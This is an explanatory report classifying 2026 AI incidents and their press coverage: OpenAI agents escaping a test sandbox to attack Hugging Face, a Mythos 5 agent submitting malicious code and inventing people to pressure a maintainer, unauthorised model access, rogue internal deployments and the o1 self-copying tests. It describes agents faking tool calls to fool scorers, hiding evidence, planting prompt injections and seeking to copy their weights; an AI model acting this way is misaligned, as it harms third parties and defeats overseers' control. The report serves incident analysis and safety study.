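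The investigation was substantial within its scope. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

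The length of the transcripts was a harder problem. Many ran to millions of tokens, so GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. It made mistakes that the investigators sometimes caught late, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The broad findings are reasonably secure, because the investigators checked some of them by hand and they largely match OpenAI's account. Finer details, such as how many agents had a given motive, are less certain.

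### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI's account of the motive changed. When it first disclosed the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. In August it still called this a main cause, but added that many agents already had the right flag and were worried about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues treat worry about the scorer as the main motive. The evidence favours their version, since an agent that already has the answer has little reason to steal it. Some agents probably were looking for solutions, however.

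Of the login tokens found on 10 July, OpenAI's August report counted 14 that worked, while the August report by Wijk and colleagues mentioned two. Either number would have been enough for the attack. The reports also differ on whether agents succeeded in falsifying their records. OpenAI said none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of their transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another or altered the result. All the cases they found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. Faked calls still matter for any investigation that relies on transcripts, including OpenAI's.

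Hugging Face's first account described a smaller loss than OpenAI's did. The Record reported that Hugging Face had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI later added the four code repositories to that list and reported that agents had changed a private repository, though nothing they wrote went into Hugging Face's live service. Hugging Face was still investigating when it made its statement, so the two accounts need not conflict.

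Published figures for the size of the attack also measure different things. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its logs. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives this figure as about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. OpenAI dates the compromise itself to 11–13 July, so the longer period may include the agents' preparations. METR and Redwood counted 70,000 messages and files that agents used to communicate with each other, many of them about other ways to cheat.

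OpenAI's first disclosure also gave a misleading impression of how the company learned of the attack on Hugging Face. In a passage about that attack, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered "this anomalous activity internally". The August report makes clear that the alert came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and concerned the separate intrusion into OpenAI's own network. The first disclosure also omitted the message board. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) covered a conference talk in early August in which OpenAI described the board and the earlier takeover of Artifactory.

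OpenAI also changed its description of the models. In July, it called the main one a "pre-release model", then clarified a week later that it was a research prototype never intended for release. It added that no model planned for upcoming release had helped to exploit Hugging Face. This statement is still consistent with the August report, but only because the relative of Astra in that report attacked OpenAI's network rather than Hugging Face.

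## Cases that fit no single class

The attack on Hugging Face was a sandbox escape by almost any definition. Other cases are harder to classify. An agent can do harm without leaving its sandbox, outsiders can use a secret model without getting a copy of it, and one kind of failure can cause another.

### An agent that had permission to be online

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent had also researched the project's maintainers and invented several people to pressure one maintainer into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission,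 the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

The agent was taking part in a hacking exercise that UK AISI ran 122 times with seven models. UK AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in ten runs, nine with Mythos 5 and one with GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but said only human vigilance had prevented it in several cases.

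Mythos 5 had permission to use the internet and used it for something UK AISI had never meant to allow. This isn't a sandbox escape even under a broad definition, because UK AISI had opened the connection on purpose so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. The agents ran inside virtual machines, and none tried to break out or to attack UK AISI's own systems. Nobody needed a jailbreak, because UK AISI had also turned off the filters against hacking. No weights were exfiltrated.

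The incidents at Irregular, where Claude also attacked real organisations over an open connection, count as escapes only because the testers had meant to keep the connection closed. The agents at Irregular and UK AISI behaved in much the same way, so the label "escape" is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. The label is more useful for finding out what went wrong in the test. A check of the network settings would probably have caught the problem at Irregular, but at UK AISI the settings were as intended and the mistake was the decision behind them. UK AISI admitted that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic noted that by October, open internet access was no longer standard in UK AISI's cyber tests.

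UK AISI published the prompt it had used. Schneier (2026) objected in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes and broken no rules. UK AISI agreed that it had neither told the agents to avoid social engineering nor limited what they could do online.

Later experiments partly support this objection. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model from a summary of its work when it was about to submit the malicious code, and simulated everything that happened next. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. With about four of these edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone.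 But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only three of 25 samples.

An explicit rule might therefore have prevented most of the attacks, as Schneier's objection implies. The lack of a rule does not fully explain them, though, because the model went ahead in situations where it identified the harm in its own answers. Its reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but human programmers who use Claude keep such files too.

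Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked even though they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have held back partly because it suspected that someone was testing it.

Cases like this need their own label, such as *unauthorised action through permitted access*. A sandbox can prevent such actions only by removing some of that access, so the alternative is to monitor how the agent uses it. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the experiment was "good science and reasonable practice" but that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. UK AISI (2026) has since concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

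### Outsiders using a model they did not have

In April 2026, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release to selected companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that they had used it regularly since, and that they supported their claims with screenshots and a live demonstration. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, wrote that the group had relied partly on the access of someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had found no evidence that the activity extended beyond that environment.

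Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes unauthorised access to Mythos, although the article's headline, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, suggests that the model itself got out. None of these reports suggests that anyone copied the weights. The users were roughly like someone who borrows an employee's login to search a company's database. They could send prompts to the model, but could not copy it, retrain it or keep it running after Anthropic cut off their access.

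This was not a jailbreak, though the reason is less obvious. Anthropic had restricted access to the model because of its hacking ability, and these users got around that restriction. A jailbreak changes what a model will do for someone, not who can send it requests. The reports don't say whether the users also had to get past any refusals, which would have been a separate jailbreak. If they did not, better training to refuse requests from the public would have made no difference, and the remedy would be tighter control over contractors' accounts.

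This was *unauthorised access to a model*, an ordinary computer-security failure that none of the three classes covers. While it lasts, it can do as much damage as a jailbreak, because the users may get help that Anthropic intended only for vetted partners. However, it is much easier to stop than weight theft.

### Unauthorised agents inside the company

In a *rogue internal deployment*, copies of a model run on the developer's own systems without the developer's knowledge or permission. METR assessed this possibility in its first Frontier Risk Report (May 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used the models internally.

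METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents working inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months. That forecast is now more than six months old, so the reassuring part of the conclusion may be out of date.

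"Plausibly" also matters because METR was judging what agents could do and did not report that any had started a rogue deployment. Its evidence about motive mostly concerned agents trying to finish their work. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. An agent might still start unauthorised copies to get more help with a task, and a developer would have reason to worry about that too.

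The report also documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These included sandbox escapes, invented results and attempts to hide evidence, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026), so it would be wrong to quote the figure as 44 escapes or 44 rogue deployments.

A rogue deployment need not involve any of the three failures. The weights stay on the company's machines, so nobody has exfiltrated them. An agent that already has permission to start programs on those machines may not have to escape from a sandbox either. The developer has lost track of what is running on its own chips, and defences against theft may not help it find out. Anthropic's computing clusters, for instance, block outgoing traffic by default, which makes the weights harder to remove but would not reveal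 copies that stay inside. A more relevant measure, which Anthropic also takes, is to record more of what happens on each machine so that unexpected activity becomes visible. Until a copy leaves, the company can switch off every machine involved once it has identified them.

One reported case at OpenAI can't be classified without more detail. Reuters reported, in one sentence citing an unnamed source, that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests of OpenAI's models. *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* (2026), an essay calling for more information, says this probably means that the models disconnected their monitors, which would make it a rogue internal deployment. But it acknowledges that developers might have disabled the monitors themselves, perhaps by accident. If some other monitor was still working, the deployment would have been only partly rogue.

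Outsiders rarely have the records they would need for a check, and what they can see depends on their agreement with the company. For example, METR's later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on a single internal document, the risk report itself, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR expects different terms in future.

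### Weights that are already public

Anyone may download an open-weight model and retrain it to stop refusing, so a person can end up with an unguarded model without crossing any of the three boundaries. The three terms still apply to some uses of such a model. If a shop builds a customer-service chatbot on an open-weight model and adds its own filters, a customer can jailbreak the chatbot. If a hospital retrains the same model on private records and keeps the new weights secret, a thief who copies them has exfiltrated weights, even though the original model is free to download. The 2023 leak of LLaMA was also exfiltration, because Meta had not made those weights public.

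A sandbox escape may be worse than usual if the agent's weights are on the same computer, because the agent may then be able to copy itself elsewhere. The original developer couldn't stop the copies, and the person who had been running the agent could stop only those on machines they controlled.

The three classes leave out the developer's decision to publish the weights, which matters most for open-weight models. A developer that publishes them deliberately gives up the control that a theft would have taken from it. Whether that is wise depends on what the model can do and who benefits from having it, and calling the release a leak or an escape doesn't help to answer that.

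### When one failure causes another

A prompt injection can cause a sandbox escape by handoff. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a public comment about a project. A programmer's coding agent obeys it by adding a command to a settings file, and a tool outside the sandbox later runs that command. This is not a jailbreak, because the programmer asked for nothing forbidden and the model may have had no reason to refuse an ordinary change to a file.

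During UK AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 attempted the first step of such an attack by planting instructions where it thought other people's AI tools might read and follow them. In the simulated reruns by Järviniemi and colleagues, the model considered putting an instruction in a public GitHub discussion, noticed that a real person was active there, and decided the discussion was "presumably staged".

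UK AISI reported that the attempts failed. If one had succeeded, investigators would have needed different labels for the two agents. Mythos 5 was still acting through access that UK AISI had given it. The other agent would have been the target of a prompt injection. It would also have escaped its sandbox if it had one and the resulting command ran outside it. Calling the episode an "AI escape" would wrongly suggest that Mythos 5 had escaped.

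A prompt injection can succeed without a sandbox escape. An agent that is allowed to read and send email can forward private messages to an attacker without exceeding its permissions. Investigators can describe such attacks with the three classes only if they label each step separately and add prompt injection as a fourth label.

### Questions for sorting an incident

METR wants investigations of serious incidents to establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards. According to The Decoder, METR also wants to know whether the agents deceived people or colluded with one another. The aim is to find out why an agent misbehaved, which could take months. Classifying an incident requires fewer facts, but even those may be missing. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public incident databases rely on voluntary reports and usually lack sensitive information,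 such as an agent's written reasoning. "Unknown" is therefore a reasonable answer to any of the questions below. If an incident had several steps, each step needs its own answers.

1. Who acted, and what had someone asked them to do? A user seeking forbidden help suggests a jailbreak. If hidden text misled the agent, it was a prompt injection.
2. Were the safeguards on? If the developer had switched them off, the incident was not a jailbreak.
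3. What did the agent or person reach, and had anyone meant to allow it? An agent that reaches a system its operators meant to put off limits has escaped its sandbox. An agent that misuses a connection it was given has not. A person who gets into a restricted model has gained unauthorised access to it.
4. Where are the weights now? An unauthorised copy outside the developer's control means exfiltration, and one running secretly on the developer's own machines means a rogue internal deployment. If the weights were already public, a further copy is neither.
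5. Who can still switch the model off, and what would remain afterwards? The answer should cover stolen passwords and programs left on other machines as well as the model itself.

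## How news coverage and online debate used the words

Some headlines about AI incidents have misidentified the boundary involved, and some commentators have treated real escapes as if nothing had happened. Nobody appears to have published a content analysis of the coverage or a survey of what the public understands by an AI "escape". Individual articles can therefore serve as examples of the confusion, but they aren't evidence of how common it is.

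Much of the confusion probably comes from the word "escape". Many people imagine a model copying itself to servers elsewhere and running there without its developer, which would be self-exfiltration. In the incidents of 2026, as far as anyone has shown, only the agents' commands reached new computers. Samuel Hammond reserves the term "rogue AI" for a system that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control, a distinction that appears in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*.

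### The ChatGPT model that tried to copy itself

In December 2024, OpenAI published results from Apollo Research's tests of its new o1 model. Apollo told o1 to achieve its goal "at all cost" and let it find memos about a plan to replace it. In 2% of these tests, o1 tried to copy what appeared to be its own weights over the replacement model.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT o1 model will try to escape* mentioned that the escape attempt happened in testing, but left out Apollo's instruction and that no real weights were involved. TIME's *New Tests Reveal AI Capacity for Deception* was much clearer about a similar test of Claude 3 Opus. The file copied in that test was "not the model itself", because Apollo's researchers had no access to the model's files and could not have supplied them.

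In TIME's account, Claude reasoned that it could copy itself to "the new server", where the fictional company planned to run Claude's replacement. So even within the story, a successful copy would have been closer to a rogue internal deployment than to exfiltration.

Transformer's *OpenAI's new model tried to avoid being shut down* first appeared without mentioning that Apollo had told o1 to pursue its goal at all costs. An update soon added this detail, with an apology, and explained that o1 had never tried to copy itself without that prompt, though Google's Gemini 1.5 had. The article still called the result notable, because Apollo never told o1 to copy itself or avoid shutdown, and an ordinary user might well give a model the same instruction. This is a fair point about how models behave, but it doesn't show whether they could access their own weights.

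Futurism did report the instruction but misread the 2% figure, calling it a meaningful proportion "in software used by millions of people". The figure was a share of staged tests, not ordinary conversations. Futurism also wrote that o1's attempts largely failed only because the model was not yet powerful enough, but a more powerful model could not have copied its weights either, because the test environment didn't contain them.

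The Daily Mail's story, which an Australian site reprinted as *‘Scheming’ ChatGPT AI bot tried to stop itself being shut down* (Bowkett), quoted the instruction in full. X lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. One from 2 January, preserved in Birdwatch Archive (2025), pointed out the "at all costs" prompt and linked to Transformer's article. The fact-checking site Snopes told its newsletter readers that it was "Not Time to Worry Just Yet".

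Urbain (2025) nevertheless repeated the story in a stronger form in *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators*, a report for the news agency AFP. Urbain wrote that o1 had "tried to download itself onto external servers" and denied it when "caught red-handed". The word "external" made a copy within one fictional company sound like an escape from it. Urbain did explain later in the report that such behaviour emerged only when researchers stress-tested models with extreme scenarios.

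Within weeks, Moorhouse (2025), in *Concerning actions of ChatGPT model when threatened with shut down*, wrote on the entertainment site LADbible that o1 had "reportedly copied itself onto another server". The social media post Moorhouse quoted as evidence mentioned only an attempt. DESIblitz's *OpenAI o1 tried to copy itself before shutdown* added that, according to unnamed sources, someone had detected the transfer and stopped it partway through. By TIME's account, this could not have happened, because the model had no real weights to transfer.

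### The Mythos Preview stories

Claude Mythos Preview got out of a sandbox in a test that Anthropic described in April 2026, so headlines that called it an escape used the word correctly. Some of the coverage left out that a simulated user had told the model to try to get out.

Daily Caller News Foundation's *Powerful AI Model Broke Out Of Its Digital Cage* reported that the model had "defied security parameters" and bragged about it by email to a researcher. The article quoted Anthropic's system card at length, starting from the words "The model succeeded". The preceding sentence in the card, reproduced in *Excerpts and Notes on Mythos Model Card*, describes the instruction to escape and send a message, so the email was part of the task. The model's unrequested boasting was on public websites, where it posted details of its exploit.

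Landymore's *Anthropic Warns That “Reckless” Claude Mythos Escaped a Sandbox Environment During Testing* did report the instruction, but then compared the test with the o1 story. Landymore wrote that an older ChatGPT had tried to self-exfiltrate in a simulation and so "wasn't actually able to pull off the feat, unlike Mythos Preview". The older model had tried to copy itself, while Mythos Preview got onto the internet and copied nothing. A reader could easily conclude from the comparison that Mythos Preview had exfiltrated itself.

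Landymore quoted the footnote in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* about the researcher receiving the model's email "while eating a sandwich in a park". The article left out the fact in the footnote directly before it, that the weights were on a separate system. Readers needed that fact to tell a sandbox escape from weight exfiltration.

The commentary *How scary is Claude Mythos* retells the test, including the instruction, as proof that Mythos escaping containment "isn't just speculation". The model did escape the sandbox, but according to the same footnote it did not get past Anthropic's wider defences. The AI Incident Database's *Cybersecurity* page describes the test briefly and accurately. According to its entry, testers instructed the model to get around the sandbox's network restrictions and contact a researcher, and the model later posted details of its method online.

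Other writers understated the test's significance. In *The Anthropic scam?*, theaicommons wrote that Mythos did what it was asked "and a little more", in an experiment "designed to let it happen". Anthropic let the model try, but had not built the sandbox to let it succeed, and it found the "little more" to be the more concerning part.

A US government order of June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The stated reason was a jailbreak. In *The Mythos Anomaly*, quantummarmelade then cited unnamed sources for the idea that Mythos "had not merely been stolen" but had escaped. This speculation turned a report about a user's prompts into a story about weight theft and then self-exfiltration. No public evidence supports either claim.

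By July, a more careful article had also left out the instruction to escape. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), published in TIME, says Anthropic "realized" that Mythos had gained unauthorised access when the researcher got the email. Leaving out the instruction makes a test that went further than intended look like an escape that took Anthropic by surprise.

### "Rogue", "jailbreak" and "escape" in July and August 2026

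After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, many journalists used the word "rogue". It appears in the titles of Fortune's *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. The word doesn't specify which boundary the models crossed, so readers have to guess.

Experts disagreed about whether the word was fair. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward rejected it: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research accepted the word for behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it implied that the model had developed malicious goals. Hobbhahn's view fits the evidence better, because many of the agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task.

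The Daily Mail's headline, which Rick (2026), in *When AI “Goes Rogue”*, examined the next day, had a model that "'escaped' into the internet". This suggests that the model itself was now somewhere online, when only its commands and connections had got there. CNBC managed to name roughly the right boundary in a headline of similar length, reporting that OpenAI's models "broke out of training environment to hack Hugging Face". (It was a test environment.)

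TIME's headline was about lost control, and Booth wrote that observers saw the attack as the first real case of a loss-of-control scenario. Whether it was one depends on how loss of control is defined. The agents acted for days without OpenAI's knowledge, but OpenAI could stop them once it understood what was happening. OpenAI called the incident a warning that such events were possible, and wrote of models approaching a level that "could allow for real loss of control".

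The newsletter The Peak wrote that OpenAI's model had pulled off a "Shawshank Redemption-level jailbreak". The phrase works as a joke about a prison film, but in current AI usage "jailbreak" suggests that someone tricked the model into dropping its safeguards. The Peak explained a few lines later that OpenAI had disabled the safeguards itself, so nobody had needed to trick the model into dropping them.

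After Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests, many writers grouped its incidents with OpenAI's. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* used "escape" for both, and its headline reads as though the models had left the two companies. The newsletter explained that OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox, but said only that Claude got online from "supposedly sealed-off environments". It did not mention that the testers had left the connection open. This omission makes the Claude incidents look like evidence of skill at breaking out of sandboxes, when the tests mainly showed what Claude would do with an open connection.

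TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* grouped Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta had reported that one of its models attacked another company's systems during a test, also at Irregular and also because of a misconfiguration. The article explained that the Anthropic and Meta sandboxes had internet access by mistake, while OpenAI's models had chained together several attacks. But it also said the main reason for the escapes was that the models "are designed to do exactly that". The models' task was to break into specified targets, which did not include leaving the sandbox.

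| Wording | Boundary a reader might infer | What happened | Did the article put it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Guide: "will try to escape" | Around the weights | A staged test with no real weights | No |
| Moorhouse: "copied itself onto another server" | Around the weights | The same staged test | No |
| Daily Caller News Foundation: "Broke Out Of Its Digital Cage" | Around the sandbox | A sandbox escape by exploit, on request | No mention of the request to escape |
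| The Peak: "jailbreak" | Refusals and filters | A sandbox escape by exploit, with safeguards off | Yes |
| Center for AI Safety: "Internal Models Escape" | Around the weights | Sandbox escapes, by exploit at OpenAI and misconfiguration at Anthropic | Only for OpenAI |
| TechRadar: "going 'rogue'" | None in particular | The same, plus a misconfiguration at Meta | Mostly |

Casey Newton, in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, also discussed the Hugging Face attack alongside an earlier case in which Claude Opus 4 tried to steal its own weights, but noted that the earlier case came from controlled testing. Newton then predicted that a model that can escape its sandbox "could eventually exfiltrate its weights". This prediction leaves out the separate defences around the weights, which nobody has shown the agents getting past.

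### Khlaaf's criticism of the coverage

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety contractor at OpenAI, thought journalists were telling the wrong story. In a post on X that Common Dreams quoted, Khlaaf wrote that the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control" lead to groupthink. Khlaaf thought people lacked the skills to tell autonomy from faulty reward functions (the rules that score a model's behaviour in training) in an AI working "on a task it was directed and given access to do", and added that few understood the limits of sandboxing.

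AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* quotes Khlaaf more fully from an interview. Khlaaf said that this was "a story about OpenAI's lack of responsibility" and that basic engineering could have "perfectly prevented" the incident. Khlaaf called talk of autonomy or intent a "convenient framing" that let OpenAI avoid blame while making its models look extremely powerful. Khlaaf also told TIME that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that this one was never truly sealed, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software.

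OpenAI's own account supports much of this, including that the agents got out through the download service and that the company was not running the monitors. OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating, such as looking for hidden evaluation code, became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. The training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the hacking test.

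The account is harder to reconcile with Khlaaf's description of the task. OpenAI directed the agents to attack test software and gave them access to the download service, but not access to the wider internet or permission to attack Hugging Face. One agent reasoned that the user had asked it to "exploit target, not external HF". A faulty reward also doesn't fully explain the attack. It may have taught the model bad habits, but OpenAI's scorer gave the agents no extra credit for breaking into Hugging Face.

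"Perfectly prevented" is probably too strong a claim about ordinary precautions. OpenAI said it had "tested and validated" the sandbox and that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws, which a check of the settings would not have found. Physically disconnecting the test from the internet, a practice Khlaaf knew from auditing nuclear plants, would have blocked this route. OpenAI has an obvious interest in stressing how hard the flaws were to foresee, but they were real, and the company had to report one of them to Artifactory's maker.

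In its August report, OpenAI described the agents' actions as ones "that no human directed". This is accurate, though it draws attention away from the people who designed the test. OpenAI also acknowledged in the report that the incident "should never have occurred" and listed its own failures in some detail, so Khlaaf's charge of evasion applies better to the first disclosure in July than to the August report.

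Ann Dooms, a professor at the Free University of Brussels (VUB), made a similar argument in a newspaper article that VUB republished. Dooms complained that describing the agents as if they were people shields technical blunders from scrutiny and even earns OpenAI admiration. Newton accepted that such language can help developers avoid blame, but argued that AI companies can be responsible for what their models do without fully controlling them, and that the Hugging Face attack demonstrated both.

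### Reducing every case to human error

Some people who objected to the "rogue" headlines overemphasized OpenAI's configuration mistakes. *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems* quotes TechCrunch's report that OpenAI had "failed to properly configure" its isolated environment. OpenAI did make at least one such mistake, the shared login, but the agents got onto the internet by exploiting flaws. A developer that took TechCrunch's account as complete might check its settings and consider itself safe.

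The title of Mogull (2026), *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked*, is another overstatement, because OpenAI had not asked the model to attack another company. Mogull was right, however, that the model was pursuing its assigned objective and had not turned against anyone.

ndurner, in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, passed on a better way to put this. The models were "means-misaligned", pursuing the goal they were given by forbidden methods, and were not "ends-misaligned", which would mean wanting something else. This leaves room for both the company's mistakes and the model's. But ndurner also argued that everything followed from OpenAI's choices: it set the goal, supplied the tools, removed the guardrails and "left one network path open". That last phrase makes the path sound like an unlocked door, although ndurner had correctly reported a few lines earlier that the models found an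 unknown flaw in it.

ndurner later added Anthropic's July account of its own incidents and summed up its conclusion as "merely an operational error, thus easily fixed". Anthropic abandoned that position within weeks and also blamed the models' own behaviour, which better network settings would not change.

*AI Sandbox Escape Spectacle* separates the cases more carefully than most news coverage did, although it confusingly uses "jailbreak" for sandbox escapes too. It distinguishes OpenAI's models, which broke through a security barrier, from Anthropic's and Meta's, which used access that people had left open. But it then dismisses most of the incidents as sloppy configuration and publicity. Open access explains how Claude Opus 4.7 could reach real systems, but not why it kept attacking them after realising they were real, which the essay itself reports happened in all four of its runs.

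The essay's criticism applies better to another claim from the same summer. A security company, Frontier Security, announced that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had escaped its sandbox in Inspect, UK AISI's testing software. According to the essay, the sandbox allowed outgoing connections, and Kimi K3 used one to download the test's answers from GitHub, without exploiting a flaw or breaking into anything. UK AISI called the company's claims inaccurate and irresponsible, because users of Inspect have to set their own network rules.

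If Frontier Security had meant to keep the model offline, this was still a sandbox escape by misconfiguration. It was also ordinary cheating, and poor evidence that Kimi K3 was a formidable hacking model, as the company's chief executive believed.

### The "publicity stunt" reading

Many people online suspected that OpenAI was advertising. Alderson, in *The first known runaway AI agent*, had the impression that most commenters thought so, and Newton saw the same argument on Bluesky. Neither counted how many people held this view, and the people who reply to a technology writer are not a representative sample of the public.

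Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* mostly reports the weaker form of this suspicion, that the attack was real but OpenAI presented it to its own advantage. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He thought the real story was recklessness, because OpenAI had reduced the guardrails, used a poor sandbox and not watched closely enough to stop the attack. Heather Ceylan, head of security at the software company Box, found the presentation "a little too clean", because both companies came out looking good.

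These complaints are reasonable, since the first disclosure was incomplete and in one place misleading. But neither Hutchins nor Ceylan suggested that the break-in was fake, and Hutchins's criticism makes sense only if the break-in happened.

The strong form of the claim, that OpenAI staged or invented the incident, is very unlikely given the order of events. As Alderson pointed out, Hugging Face reported the attack five days before OpenAI's disclosure and did not name OpenAI. According to TIME, Hugging Face had also gone to the police before it knew who was responsible. Alderson struggled to see what OpenAI would gain from headlines about a dangerous AI escaping its lab. An anonymous OpenAI employee told TIME that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company, and OpenAI would probably not have kept those quiet if it wanted to advertise them.

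Anthropic faced the same charge. Ilia Kolochenko, founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told TechRadar that its July disclosure looked like "quite an unimpressive marketing move" in response to the attention OpenAI was getting. Anthropic had a motive to compare itself favourably with OpenAI, and did so in its first report. But it later disclosed a fourth incident and withdrew its most flattering explanation of the first three, which is hard to explain as marketing.

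Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, as the column discloses, complained that people who deny AI risks are "obsessed with the definitions of terms" and use them to avoid the underlying issues. The complaint is fair for some arguments about whether an agent can have intent, since the answer makes no difference to a company whose servers the agent has broken into. But other definitions affect what people do next. A developer that mistakes an exploited sandbox flaw for a jailbreak may work on better refusals and leave the flaw unfixed.

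## What US officials did and were told in 2026

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department responded to a reported jailbreak with an export order, which legally restricts foreign access to technology. As a result, Anthropic withdrew its two newest models for all users. A month later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped their sandboxes and attacked Hugging Face. Members of Congress responded by proposing federal testing, audits, liability and a power to shut models down, but only some of these proposals addressed what had gone wrong.

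### From Amazon's report to the export order

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners. Within days, Amazon researchers jailbroke Fable 5 and got it to find software flaws and write exploit code for one of them.

Herrera and Nolan (2026) reconstructed how the finding reached the White House in *The week that changed AI*. Amazon had already told Anthropic about it. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up during a call with officials about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but said he was also concerned about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including other companies'. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called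 officials that evening or the next morning.

An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m. Its central sentence, reprinted in NewsTimes (2026), required a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer" of either model to any foreign person, anywhere. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

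In the letter, Lutnick gave a reason other than a jailbreak. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, said officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

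### What each side said

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. By this account, Amodei refused and the administration "reluctantly" issued the order. Sacks wanted the order lifted once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak.

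Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over jailbreaks this narrow, no leading developer could release a new model.

The two sides still disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to act. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the model. Anthropic's source said the 1 p.m. call included no details of the threat.

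Anthropic's first statement also described the discovery of flaws without mentioning the exploit code, which the company acknowledged on 30 June. The exploit code counts in the government's favour, because Anthropic's own rules list exploit development among the requests that Fable 5's filters should block. Anthropic called the behaviour a borderline case and routine defensive work.

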